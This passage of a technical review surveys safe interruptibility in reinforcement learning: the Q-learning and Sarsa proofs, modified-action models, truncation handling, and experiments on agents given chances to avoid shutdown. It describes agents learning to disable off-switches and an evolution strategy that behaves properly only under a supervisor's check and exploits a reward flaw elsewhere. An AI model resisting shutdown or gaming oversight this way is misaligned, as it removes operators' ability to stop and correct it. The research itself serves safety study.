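Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with a triple, ⟨I, θ, π_INT⟩. The function I determines from the agent's history whether an interruption should start, for instance because an operator has sent a signal or the robot is at the edge of a cliff. The number θ, between 0 and 1, limits the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The interruption policy, π_INT, chooses the agent's actions during the interruption.

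If the agent's own policy is π, the probability that it takes action a in state s is:

θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

With I(s) = 1 and θ = 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times in ten and its own policy otherwise. θ is therefore part of the agent's program, not the probability that somebody presses the button. A value below 1 means that the agent ignores some of the presses.

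### The definition and the two-state example

An agent is safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it acts as well as it could if there were never another. In symbols:

V*(hₜ) − V_π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

Here hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, including interruptions. V* is the best value the agent could achieve from that point without further interruptions, and V_π is the value its own policy would achieve. For every choice of I and π_INT, there must be a sequence of values for θ that approaches 1 while the gap between V* and V_π still approaches zero. A weaker version of the definition only requires the average gap over all steps to approach zero.

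Both values start from the same history, so if an interruption leaves the robot in a distant storeroom, the definition penalizes the agent only for bad decisions from then on, not for the bad position.

The earlier two-state example, with γ = 0.5, shows how an agent can fail. In the first state, the agent can stay for 0.9 points or go on to the second state for 1 point. In the second state, going on with the task earns another point, but an interruption forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, always going on is worth 2 and always staying is worth 1.8.

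With interruptions, the value of going on is at most:

1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 2 − θ/2

The middle term is the expected reward in the second state. The last term assumes that no interruption reduces the agent's reward after that, so the true value may be lower. For any θ above 0.4, the agent collects more reward by staying in the first state. At θ = 0.5, for example, the upper limit is 1.75, which is less than 1.8.

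An agent that stays there is never interrupted again, so its behaviour is optimal as long as interruptions remain possible. But if they stopped for good, it would still earn 1.8 when it could earn 2. That gap of 0.2 never shrinks, so the agent doesn't meet even the weaker version of the definition.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Suppose an agent has the correct values for the uninterrupted task. In the second state, going on is worth 2 and the forced action is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent moves from the first state to the second, and an interruption then forces its next action. The targets for the move are:

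Q-learning: 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

Sarsa: 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

Only Sarsa's target uses the forced action. If θ = 0.5, half of Sarsa's targets are 2 and half are 1.5, so they average 1.75 and the agent comes to prefer staying in the first state. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa's estimates converge to the values of the interrupted policy and used this example to show that Sarsa is not safely interruptible.

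The proof for Q-learning relies on the update target, which uses the reward, the next state and the highest Q-value there. None of these depends on who chose the action, so if the agent continues to try every action in every state, its estimates converge to the values of the uninterrupted task.

Sarsa needs one change, which turns it into an algorithm called Safe Sarsa. Its target is still r + γQ(s′,a′), but the program draws a′ from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption makes the agent do something else. In the example, the action drawn is then nearly always going on, and the target is 2. As the agent explores less and less, Safe Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning.

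This work uses the standard Q-learning update, and its new parameter, θ, affects only which actions the agent takes. Riedl and Harrison instead describe it as a modification of Q-learning that stops rewards received after an interruption from changing earlier Q-values.

### The conditions of the proofs

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The learning rate must fall, but slowly enough for the agent to correct any early error. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while the share of random actions in its own policy shrinks to zero.

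Interruptions can prevent this exploration. If the agent always obeys in a state where an interruption always occurs, it never finds out what its other actions would earn there, so θ has to start below 1 and approach it slowly. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that work: θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state, and θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. In both, c′ is a constant no greater than 1, and the agent's rate of random actions falls at the same speed as 1 − θ.

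Under these schedules, the agent is slow to stop ignoring interruptions. With c′ = 1, the first makes it ignore one interruption in 10 after 100 visits to a state and one in 100 after 10,000. Under the second, it still ignores about 7 per cent after a million steps, and would need about 10⁴³ steps to reach 1 per cent. Exploration is slow too. Suppose an agent with six actions follows the first schedule in a state where an interruption always occurs. Over its first million visits, it would average about 2.4 tries of each action that it does not prefer and the interruption does not impose.

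An operator who needs the off-switch to work every time could not accept this. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues used similar schedules for groups of agents in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They point out that such schedules allow for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and that faster schedules may be enough in practice. For example, if interruptions occur on only half of the visits to a state, the agent can explore on the other half even with θ = 1. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ can rise faster in general without losing the guarantee.

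They also proved a result for a far more capable agent, which no real computer could run. It learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate. It follows the best policy for the first environment, from a fixed list, that fits everything it has observed, and it occasionally explores at random. With its original, rarer exploration, θ would have had to rise as 1 − 1/log(log t), which they considered too slow, so they made the agent explore more often. It then satisfies the weaker version of the definition with θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). They presented this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers expected reward. However, the proof concerns an agent that regains control after each interruption, not one that people switch off for good.

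### Other ways of modifying an agent's actions

An interruption is one of several reasons why a machine may not do what its policy selects. A safety filter may block some actions, or a worn motor may fail to carry out others. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covers all of these cases with one model, the modified-action Markov decision process. This model adds a single function, P_A(a|π,s), to an ordinary Markov decision process. The function gives the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The formula with θ is one example of such a function.

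They distinguish two ways an agent might learn to get around a modification. It might move to states where the modification matters less, for instance by disabling its off-switch, which they call an adversarial state incentive. Or it might shape its policy so that the modification isn't triggered, for example by appearing harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. They call this an adversarial policy incentive.

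An agent's incentives depend on what its algorithm optimises. The equation that Q-learning solves does not contain P_A, so its solution is the best policy for the task without modifications, and the agent has neither incentive. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges to this solution if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This extends the earlier result from interruptions to any modification, including one that depends on the agent's whole policy. They caution that random exploration does not guarantee that the agent tries every action often enough, because a modification can block the random actions too.

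They proved the same for Virtual Sarsa, which, like Safe Sarsa, draws the next action from the agent's own policy. Their Empirical Sarsa, like the standard algorithm, uses the action the machine executes next. It takes later modifications into account but ignores any modification of the present action, so it has the state incentive but not the policy incentive. Leike and colleagues had suggested that whether an agent learns on-policy or off-policy explains whether it adapts to interruptions. Virtual Sarsa is an exception because it learns on-policy but still ignores them.

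Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable solution. In an example by Langlois and Everitt, an agent can stop and receive 2 points, or continue for 1 point and choose again. If its policy is to always continue, a modification forces it to stop and lose 2 points. As long as the policy sometimes stops, continuing is worth more than 2, so the agent should always continue. But once it always continues, continuing is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, where 0.9 is the discount factor, so it should stop.

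The experiments compared these three algorithms with an evolution strategy, a method that tries variations of a policy and keeps those with more total reward. In one test, an agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, but 10 per cent of the time it got the one it had not chosen. Completing the task properly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 point in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acted on the real task, a supervisor checked what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

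The other two tests used small grids adapted from those of Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent could disable an off-switch on its way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves became random. The average rewards in the table follow from the policies the agents learned in the first test.

| Algorithm | Average reward under supervision | Off-switch | Whisky |
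|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −2.6 | left alone | drunk |
| Virtual Sarsa | −2.6 | left alone | drunk |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.6 | disabled | avoided |
| Evolution strategy | 2.7 | disabled | avoided |

Under supervision, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, although the supervisor stopped them every time. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulated task, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy behaved properly in the simulated task and exploited the flaw in the real one. An agent that always chose the real task and always behaved properly would have averaged 1.8 points. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents with the lowest reward arguably preferable, because their failed attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

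The whisky results show that an agent that ignores modifications to its actions, and so does not learn from interruptions, also does not learn from damage to itself. Designers could correct this by recording the action the agent chose instead of the random one it carried out. Drinking whisky would then make every later choice less reliable in the data, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. This works only if the modification depends on the policy's choice in the current state and not on the rest of the policy.

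### Why Riedl and Harrison's agent disabled its switch

A Q-learner that records the action it chose learns to avoid whisky, and would learn to avoid interruptions in the same way. This helps explain why a Q-learning agent disabled its off-switch in Riedl and Harrison's experiment without a simulation, even though Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible.

Riedl and Harrison do not specify which action their program recorded while the operator was in control. If it recorded the agent's choice, a robot that chose to stay at work while the operator drove it one cell away received a target of 89 for staying. Enough of these targets would lower the value of staying wherever the switch still worked. The agent would then be learning from transitions that include the interruption, and the proof would not apply.

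The proof may not apply even if the program recorded the executed action. In their grid, the agent can observe that someone has pressed the switch, so the work cell with the switch pressed is a separate state. There the operator always takes over, and the agent never tries to stay. If the operator drives it three moves away and then releases it, the only action in its data for that state is worth:

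−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 79.1 = 54.95

Without the press, the work cell is worth 100. The maximum in the Q-learning target does not help, because the estimate for staying with the switch pressed is still at its starting value of zero. Each press therefore looks like a loss that disabling the switch would prevent.

If θ were below 1, the robot would sometimes ignore the press and stay, earning 10 points for that step as usual. The estimate for staying with the switch pressed would then climb towards 100, and a press would no longer lower the value of working. Langlois and Everitt's off-switch test avoided this difficulty because half the time the agent got through the cell where interruptions started, and so learned what lay beyond it.

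Even with enough exploration, the result depends on the rewards and transitions staying the same while the switch is pressed. If pressing it cuts the power for ten steps, the robot's position loses about 65 per cent of its value, as in the earlier example of a ten-step pause. No action the robot selects can avoid this loss, so Q-learning counts it as well. Leike and colleagues accordingly describe the 2016 method as overriding the agent's action instead of forcing the agent to stay in the same state.

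In El Mhamdi and colleagues' general form of this condition, the reward and the next state must not depend on whether there was an interruption, given the state and the executed action. An operator can meet this condition by steering the robot with its own motors, but usually not by picking it up and carrying it, because no motor command has that result.

Another learning machine can also break the condition. In an example by El Mhamdi and colleagues, two self-driving cars travel on a narrow road, and the passenger in the front car sometimes takes over and brakes. The rear car's data shows this as slower traffic ahead, not as one of the rear car's own actions. The passenger doesn't dare to brake when the rear car is very close, so the rear car learns to follow too closely. Using a safely interruptible algorithm in each car separately does not prevent this.

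### The restart state before learning is complete

If all of these conditions hold, the restart state has no effect on what the agent prefers in the limit. The proof holds for any interruption policy, including one that leaves the robot far from its work or next to its off-switch. The restart state is where the last imposed move led, and a poor restart state lowers only the values of moves that lead there.

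The restart state can still affect learning, because it determines where the agent gains experience. Suppose people interrupt a robot 50 times in 1,000 steps and each time leave it ten moves from its work. The robot then spends half of its steps walking back, which leaves at most half for practising its job. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that interruptions that push agents towards particular states cause more updates for some actions than for others. When several agents learn together and could settle into more than one pattern of behaviour, this imbalance may influence which one they reach.

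As with Differential Q-learning, the guarantee no longer holds if the robot restarts somewhere it cannot leave or if it permanently disables its switch.

The limit may also be a poor guide to an agent that never stops learning. Designers often keep the learning rate fixed so that the agent can adapt to changes, but the proofs require it to fall. Langlois and Everitt used a fixed rate of 0.1 in the off-switch test because a falling rate made learning extremely slow. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa moved back and forth between leaving the switch alone and disabling it, and Langlois and Everitt attributed this to the fixed rate.

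Longer targets weaken the protection as well. If the robot stays at work for one step and the operator then drives it two cells away, a target for staying that adds up three steps of reward before using an estimate is:

10 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 89 = 73.17

That is almost 27 points below the correct value, although the data record every executed action correctly. The rewards for the operator's moves count towards the agent's earlier decision to stay, unless the algorithm corrects for actions that its own policy would not have taken.

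### Policy search and scheduled interruptions

Some algorithms, called policy-search methods, adjust the policy directly according to how much reward it earns, without estimating the value of individual actions. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. One of them, the evolution strategy, disabled the off-switch in Langlois and Everitt's tests. Comparing whole policies by their total reward favors those that lose less reward to interruptions, regardless of which action the data record as executed.

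REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward, behaved differently from the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt tested it on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1 points, with a modification that tended to execute whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action, so the modification usually executed the best one, and it averaged 0.55 points. Q-learning always selected the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices almost equally between the best and the middle action and averaged −0.54, less than the algorithms that ignored the modification. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to later work.

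The other problem that Orseau and Armstrong left open is interruptions that are scheduled, such as the nightly stop at two o'clock, or that the operators announce in advance.

Suppose a robot can start a job that earns 10 points on its fourth step, or do a small task that earns 3 points at once. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the job is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 if nobody interrupts it. If a nightly stop is due in two steps and would ruin the unfinished job, the robot should do the small task. A safely interruptible Q-learner still starts the job each night and earns nothing from it, because it values the job as if no stop were coming.

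Designers could record scheduled stops as part of the environment and treat only unplanned interruptions as changes of policy. The robot would then learn not to start long jobs shortly before two o'clock. But it could also learn to disable the switch, and knowing when the stop is coming makes this more attractive. At γ = 0.99 and one step per second, working without interruption is worth 1,000 points, and a robot about to stop for an hour would lose almost all of that. Disabling a nearby switch just before the stop would lower its return by only about 22 points.

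## Ending the episode or deleting the data at an interruption

When a person cuts the power or picks the robot up, the program cannot record the interruption as the agent's own action. The programmer can instead stop recording when the interruption begins and start again when the agent resumes, but the learning update still needs a value for what follows the last recorded step.

### Counting the future as zero

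The simplest option is to treat the interruption as the end of an episode. Rewards after a terminal state don't count, so the target for the last step is its reward, r. Suppose the work-cell robot stays at work and receives its 10 points, and the operator then presses the switch. The target for staying is 10, while the old estimate at γ = 0.9 is 100.

Ending the episode makes the robot learn from a short pause as if it were a permanent shutdown. This lowers the target more than even a poor restart does, since resuming three moves away gave a target of 70.19. If people interrupt the robot after a fraction q of its steps at work, ending the episode each time makes the work cell worth 10/(0.1 + 0.9q). Disabling the adjacent switch, worth 79.1, then becomes the better choice at about one interruption in 34 steps, compared with one in 12 for the restart three moves away.

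Zero is a bad outcome only for an agent that expects positive rewards. Suppose the designer subtracts 20 points from every reward, so that the robot gets −10 at work and −21 elsewhere. In a task without an end, this lowers every value by 200 and changes no preference. But an interruption that ends the episode still counts as 0. The robot now does better by interrupting itself, because staying at work is worth −100, while stepping to the switch and pressing it gives two rewards of −21, worth −39.9 after discounting.

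Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved both effects for a theoretical agent related to AIXI, an idealised general learner that no computer can run. In this theory, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions. They proved that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state in which every reward is 0.

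If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

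*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which a safe action earns 1 point and a risky action earns 2, but half the time the risky action ends everything before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of one half, and each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If the rewards were −1 and −2 instead, the values would be −1 and −2/3, and the risky action would be better.

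Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the shortfall should count as death. They consider it just as natural to say that the agent's predictions stop and the future is unknown. This reading fits an interrupted robot better, because its data have a gap but its work will continue.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that the false zero also causes problems in practical imitation learning systems, which learn a reward from an expert's demonstrations and then train an agent on it. In their example, the expert takes two moves to reach a goal, which ends the episode. The learned rewards are about 0.3 and 0.48 for these moves and nearly 0 for going back. At γ = 0.99, copying the expert earns 0.77, but going back once before finishing earns 1.06. An agent with only positive rewards can therefore earn more reward by delaying the goal.

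*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this "survival bias" and the opposite effect, caused by negative rewards, "termination bias". *DERAIL* (2020) distinguishes the two biases with a pair of small test tasks. In both tasks, the agent can end the episode early or keep moving between two states, but every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

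Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this by learning a reward, rₐ, for the state after the end, instead of assuming that it is 0. In principle, the target for the last step then becomes r + γrₐ/(1 − γ). For the work-cell robot, a reward of 10 for every later step gives 10 + 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 100, the correct value. They found that calculating the sum directly was much less stable than learning it through the usual updates.

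### Bootstrapping from the last state

An interrupted robot usually has an estimate of what its last state is worth, so the program can use that. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this for simulated robots that researchers restart after a fixed number of steps to give them more varied experience. They distinguish two cases. If the time limit is part of the task, the target y is:

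y = r at every ending

y = r + γV(s′, time left) at every other step

If the task would continue without the limit, the target is:

y = r when the task itself ends

y = r + γV(s′) at every other step, including the last one before the time limit

They say the second target is valid for any early ending that the task did not cause, including an interruption. The work-cell robot's last step then has a target of 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, so the estimate for staying does not change. The next record starts a new episode at the restart state, and no update connects the two episodes. The lost time and lost position do not affect the value of working, wherever the operator releases the robot. The restart state affects that value only if the program also learns from the jump.

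Pardo and colleagues tested this in a grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, where each move subtracted 1 point and episodes stopped after three steps. The Q-learning agent with the false zero always headed for the nearer goal. Their formula puts its value for a cell two moves from the better goal at 31.3 instead of 47.5, and for a cell three moves away at 19.7 instead of 46.0. With bootstrapping at the time limit, the agent learned to head for the 50-point goal from every cell.

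They found similar results with a neural network. A simulated one-legged robot that trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Another agent pushed a cube to one target after another. It trained for 50 steps at a time and reached far more targets in 1,000 steps than an agent trained with the false zero. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for two simulated robots that often reached the limit.

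One of their experiments tested agents that store old experience and learn from it repeatedly. The size of the store had almost no effect on Q-learning with bootstrapping, but with the false zero a larger store made it much worse, because the places where episodes ran out of time changed as the agent improved. A robot's interruptions also change as it learns, so false zeros stored early in training could keep lowering its estimates for situations where people stopped interrupting it long ago.

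Bootstrapping requires a reliable estimate for the last state. As with compensatory rewards, an error remains in a corridor where people interrupt the robot every time. If the estimate there is still at its starting value of 0, bootstrapping uses the same false zero as before. Releasing the robot in the corridor would give it the missing experience, so the restart state can still matter indirectly. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states for a similar reason.

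The first target, for tasks that actually end, can make an agent ignore what happens after the episode. In one example, the agent can wait for 0 points or jump into a trap for 1 point, after which it loses 1 point per step. An agent that knows the time limit should wait until the last step and then jump. When the hopping robot could see the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance.

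A warehouse robot that treated its two o'clock stop as the end of the task could similarly drop a box to save one second. The second target would lower the estimated value of dropping the box, because it includes the low value of a state with a box on the floor.

### Termination and truncation in software

Gymnasium, a software library of simulated reinforcement learning tasks, now distinguishes the two kinds of ending. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* defines termination as reaching a terminal state of the task, such as success or a fall. It defines truncation as an ending caused by a condition outside the task, such as a time limit imposed for practical reasons. Reaching a time limit that is part of the task counts as termination. An interruption fits the definition of truncation, but the designer has to make the off-switch set the truncation flag.

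Before version 0.26, the library mainly used a single flag, "done", to signal both termination and truncation. It now returns a separate flag for each, and the correct target is r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′), where "terminated" is 1 if the task has ended and 0 otherwise. Using "done" in place of "terminated" wrongly replaces V(s′) with zero at every truncation.

The mistake was common. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four web results for tutorials on DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, handled truncation correctly. Gymnasium's developers rejected changes that would have let old programs run without an error, because users of those programs would never have noticed the problem.

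A program that uses the right flag can still learn from the jump between the last state and the restart state. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes how Gymnasium automatically restarts parallel simulations. In one mode, the restart happens within the last step, so the observation shows the restart state and the true last state is in a separate field. In another mode, the restart takes an extra step, which leads from the last state to the restart state whatever action the agent chose. The program has to leave this step out of its training data.

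The table shows these mistakes for the work-cell robot, with a restart three moves away, γ = 0.9, and an assumed reward of 0 for the extra step.

| What the program does at the interruption | Target for staying at work |
|---|---|
| Bootstraps from the true last state | 100 |
| Bootstraps from the restart state by mistake | 81.19 |
| Learns from the extra step | 71.19 |
| Treats the interruption as termination | 10 |

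*The Value of Autoresetting* explains that methods that add up rewards over several steps must also stop their sums at the boundary, so that nothing from the new episode affects the old one. The three-step target from the previous section fell to 73.17 because it included the operator's moves. If the sum stops when the operator takes over and the target bootstraps from the work cell, the target is 100 again.

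### Deleting interrupted episodes

A more drastic option is to delete every episode that contains an interruption and train the agent on the rest. Orseau and Armstrong warned in a footnote that this is also likely to introduce a bias, and referred to a small example.

In state s₀, the agent chooses between a and b. Action b leads to s₂, where the next step earns 1/2. Action a leads to s₁, and from there the agent goes to s₃ or s₄ whatever it does. The example's Q-values follow if these two are equally likely, with a reward of 0 on the way to s₃ and 2/3 on the way to s₄:

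Q(s₁,·) = ½ × 0 + ½ × ⅔ = ⅓

Q(s₀,a) = γ/3

Q(s₀,b) = γ/2

The agent should therefore choose b. Now suppose that people interrupt it every time it enters s₃, and the program deletes those episodes. In the remaining data, s₁ always leads to s₄:

Q(s₁,·) = ⅔

Q(s₀,a) = 2γ/3

The agent now prefers a. With γ = 0.9, it expects 0.6 points from a, but a is worth only 0.3 and b is worth 0.45. Choosing a also takes the agent to s₃, where people interrupt it, in half of its episodes, whereas b never leads there. The agent gets no reward for being interrupted, but it chooses the action that can lead to interruption because the deletions remove the bad results of a and keep the good ones.

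More data would not correct the error, because the program would keep deleting the same share of episodes. If people interrupt the agent on only a fraction p of its visits to s₃, the estimate for s₁ is ⅔/(2 − p). When p is more than 2/3, this estimate is above 1/2 and a looks better than b.

Deleting an interrupted episode is harmless if it would have gone as well as the others. Suppose the program deletes the warehouse robot's rainy trips. If the robot would have earned its usual 1 point on them, the remaining trips give the correct value for carrying boxes. But if it would have slipped and dropped its box, the remaining trips make carrying boxes look better than it is.

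Martin and colleagues found a similar selection effect in AIXI, which can learn only from histories in which it has survived. Each time it survives a risk of death, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. They proved that its estimate of the risk of death on the path it actually takes approaches zero, even if the true risk does not. It can still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

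Bootstrapping avoids the bias in the five-state example because the program keeps the step from s₁ to s₃, with its reward of 0. If the estimate for s₃ is correct, the value of s₁ stays at 1/3.

### Dropping single steps when several agents learn

A program can also drop only the steps on which an interruption is in effect. For a single agent that uses one-step Q-learning, this is equivalent to bootstrapping from the last state before the interruption, provided each record includes its own next state. If the program takes the next state from the following record, it treats the first state after the interruption as if it came one step after the last recorded state before it.

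El Mhamdi and colleagues used this method for several agents that learn together, like the two cars on the narrow road. They could not use Orseau and Armstrong's definition, which compares the agent with the best possible policy. The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and agents that learn together often have no guarantee of reaching it.

Their alternative, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions, which must hold for any rule for starting interruptions and any interruption policy. First, the probability θ that an interruption takes effect must be able to rise to 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often. Second, θ must not affect any single update:

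P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here Qₜ stands for the Q-tables of all the agents. Given those tables, the state and the action, the probabilities for the next Q-table must be the same with and without interruptions. The definition does not guarantee that the agents will end up behaving well.

The result depends on what the agents can observe. If each agent sees everyone's actions and learns a value for every combination of them, Q-learning meets the definition as long as the agents explore enough. An interruption of another agent then appears in the data as a different combination of actions. But the tables become very large, since ten agents with six actions each have about 60 million combinations in every state.

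Agents that record only their own actions do not meet the definition. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 point if their choices match. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. Suppose the second agent chooses at random a tenth of the time and otherwise chooses 0. Without interruptions, choosing 0 earns the first agent a point 95 per cent of the time. With θ = 0.9, this falls to 9.5 per cent, so the first agent learns that 0 is a poor choice. It records its own actions correctly, but the change in the other agent's behaviour looks like a change in the environment.

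The proposed solution is to signal to every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent was interrupted. If one was, all the agents drop that step. In the game, the remaining steps show the second agent's normal behaviour, and the estimate returns to 0.95. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that such agents meet the definition if they explore enough and their update rule does not itself depend on θ, as in Q-learning.

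The proof relies on the condition from the previous section that interruptions affect outcomes only through the actions. Whether the program drops a step must therefore not depend directly on the step's outcome. If the program dropped every step that led to a particular state, the agents would learn that the state was unreachable, and the bias from the five-state example would return. So if an operator presses the switch because a robot has just knocked over a shelf, the program should keep the step in which the shelf fell and drop only the steps under the operator's control.

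The signal has to be reliable. Suppose only the second agent in the game is interrupted, with θ = 0.9, and the signal misses one interruption in ten. Nearly half of the remaining steps are then interrupted ones, and the first agent's estimate for choosing 0 is 0.5 instead of 0.95.

Dropping steps also discards a lot of data when there are many agents. If each of ten agents is independently interrupted on a tenth of all steps, only about 35 per cent of the steps remain. If each is interrupted on half of all steps, about one step in 1,000 remains.

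The proofs cover only Q-tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues think a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest training it more often on experience from long after the last interruption, but did not test this.

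## What trained agents have done when they could avoid being stopped

Researchers have given trained agents a chance to avoid being stopped, from small gridworld agents in 2017 to language models in 2025 and 2026. In most of these tests, the stop ended the episode or conversation, so the agent never had to work its way back from a restart state.

### The off-switch grid of 2017

Leike and colleagues built nine small environments for checking safety properties, one of which is an off-switch test. A robot in a warehouse must walk through a narrow corridor to reach a goal. When it enters one cell in the corridor, there is a 50 per cent chance that an interruption holds it there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it takes extra steps. The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at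 most 100 steps.

The robot should press the button if only reward matters. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route past the button takes 14. The longer route earns 36 points every time. The direct route earns 40 points half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −30.

Leike and colleagues judged the agents by a second score that the agents never saw. This score equals the ordinary reward in episodes without an interruption, so an agent does best on it by taking the direct route and ignoring the button.

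Two algorithms that use neural networks each trained for a million steps. A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an extended version of DQN that learns off-policy, did not. A2C's detour changed the hidden score by only about 4 points.

Rainbow's result depended on which action the program recorded. During an interruption, the program replaced the robot's move left with a move up, which kept the robot in the same cell. Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that Rainbow learned from the upward move. Otherwise, moving left would have failed half the time in the data, and the button would have looked worth the detour. This is experimental support for Orseau and Armstrong's rule that the agent should record the action it carried out.

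They also switched off the multi-step targets that Rainbow normally uses. With three-step targets, the agent in their whisky test quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which means its learning had become partly on-policy. Rainbow with its usual settings may therefore not ignore interruptions.

When the robot in this grid is interrupted, it waits for the episode to end and then starts a new one, so in this test it loses time but not position.

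### Möhn's cart-pole experiments

Another early test used the cart-pole task, in which a learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* (Möhn, early 2017) compared the standard task with a version that interrupted the learner whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit right of centre. The learner could not disable the interruption, but it could avoid it by keeping the cart left of that point.

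He tested Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a form of Sarsa that spreads each update over several earlier steps. He trained each learner from scratch at least 156 times, each time for 200 episodes of up to 500 steps. He first concluded that interruptions made Sarsa(λ) spend four to six times as many steps on the left, and Q-learning two to three times as many.

The notebook's figures do not consistently support this. In one set of runs, Sarsa(λ) spent about 6.7 steps on the left for each step on the right without interruptions and 7.2 with them, a small difference. Q-learning's ratio rose from 0.9 to 3.0. In several other runs, the ratio fell with interruptions.

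Möhn now marks this notebook as outdated and says its conclusions appear not to hold up. One fault was that the learner always chose the same action when two had equal values, which made the cart's movements lopsided. He corrected this and collected ten times as much data for a second edition, *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, but reported ending up with "more questions than answers". For example, the distribution of the cart's positions under Q-learning stayed fairly stable for six million steps and then started to change again.

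In Möhn's experiments, an interruption reset the learner and started a new episode, so these were also tests in which the learner did not resume the same task. They did not test Orseau and Armstrong's proof, because the program did not switch the learner to another policy. Möhn suggested adding that switch in later work, and letting the learner disable the interruptions.

### Training agents to be neutral about how long they run

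A more recent approach changes the reward so that the agent has no preference about when people shut it down. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have preferences only between trajectories (everything the agent does up to its shutdown) of the same length. The agent should choose at random between a short trajectory and a long one, but do its task as well as it can in either.

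The test grids contain coins and a button that delays shutdown. In one example, the agent has time to reach a coin worth 2 if it ignores the button, or a coin worth 4 if it presses the button. An agent that simply maximises coins always presses the button.

To change this, the training program runs the agent through the same grid 32 times in a row and gives it this reward for a coin:

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

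Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the length it has chosen. The current run is number i, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m makes the coin of value 2 on the short trajectory count as much as the coin of value 4 on the long one. The other factor penalises repeating the same trajectory length. If λ = 0.9 and the agent chose the long trajectory in its first four runs, the factor on the fifth run is 0.9² = 0.81 for another long trajectory and 0.9⁻² = 1.23 for a short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between the two lengths, and its best policy is to choose each with equal probability.

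Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two on-policy algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the choice. In the table, usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths equally often.

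| Model or algorithm | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
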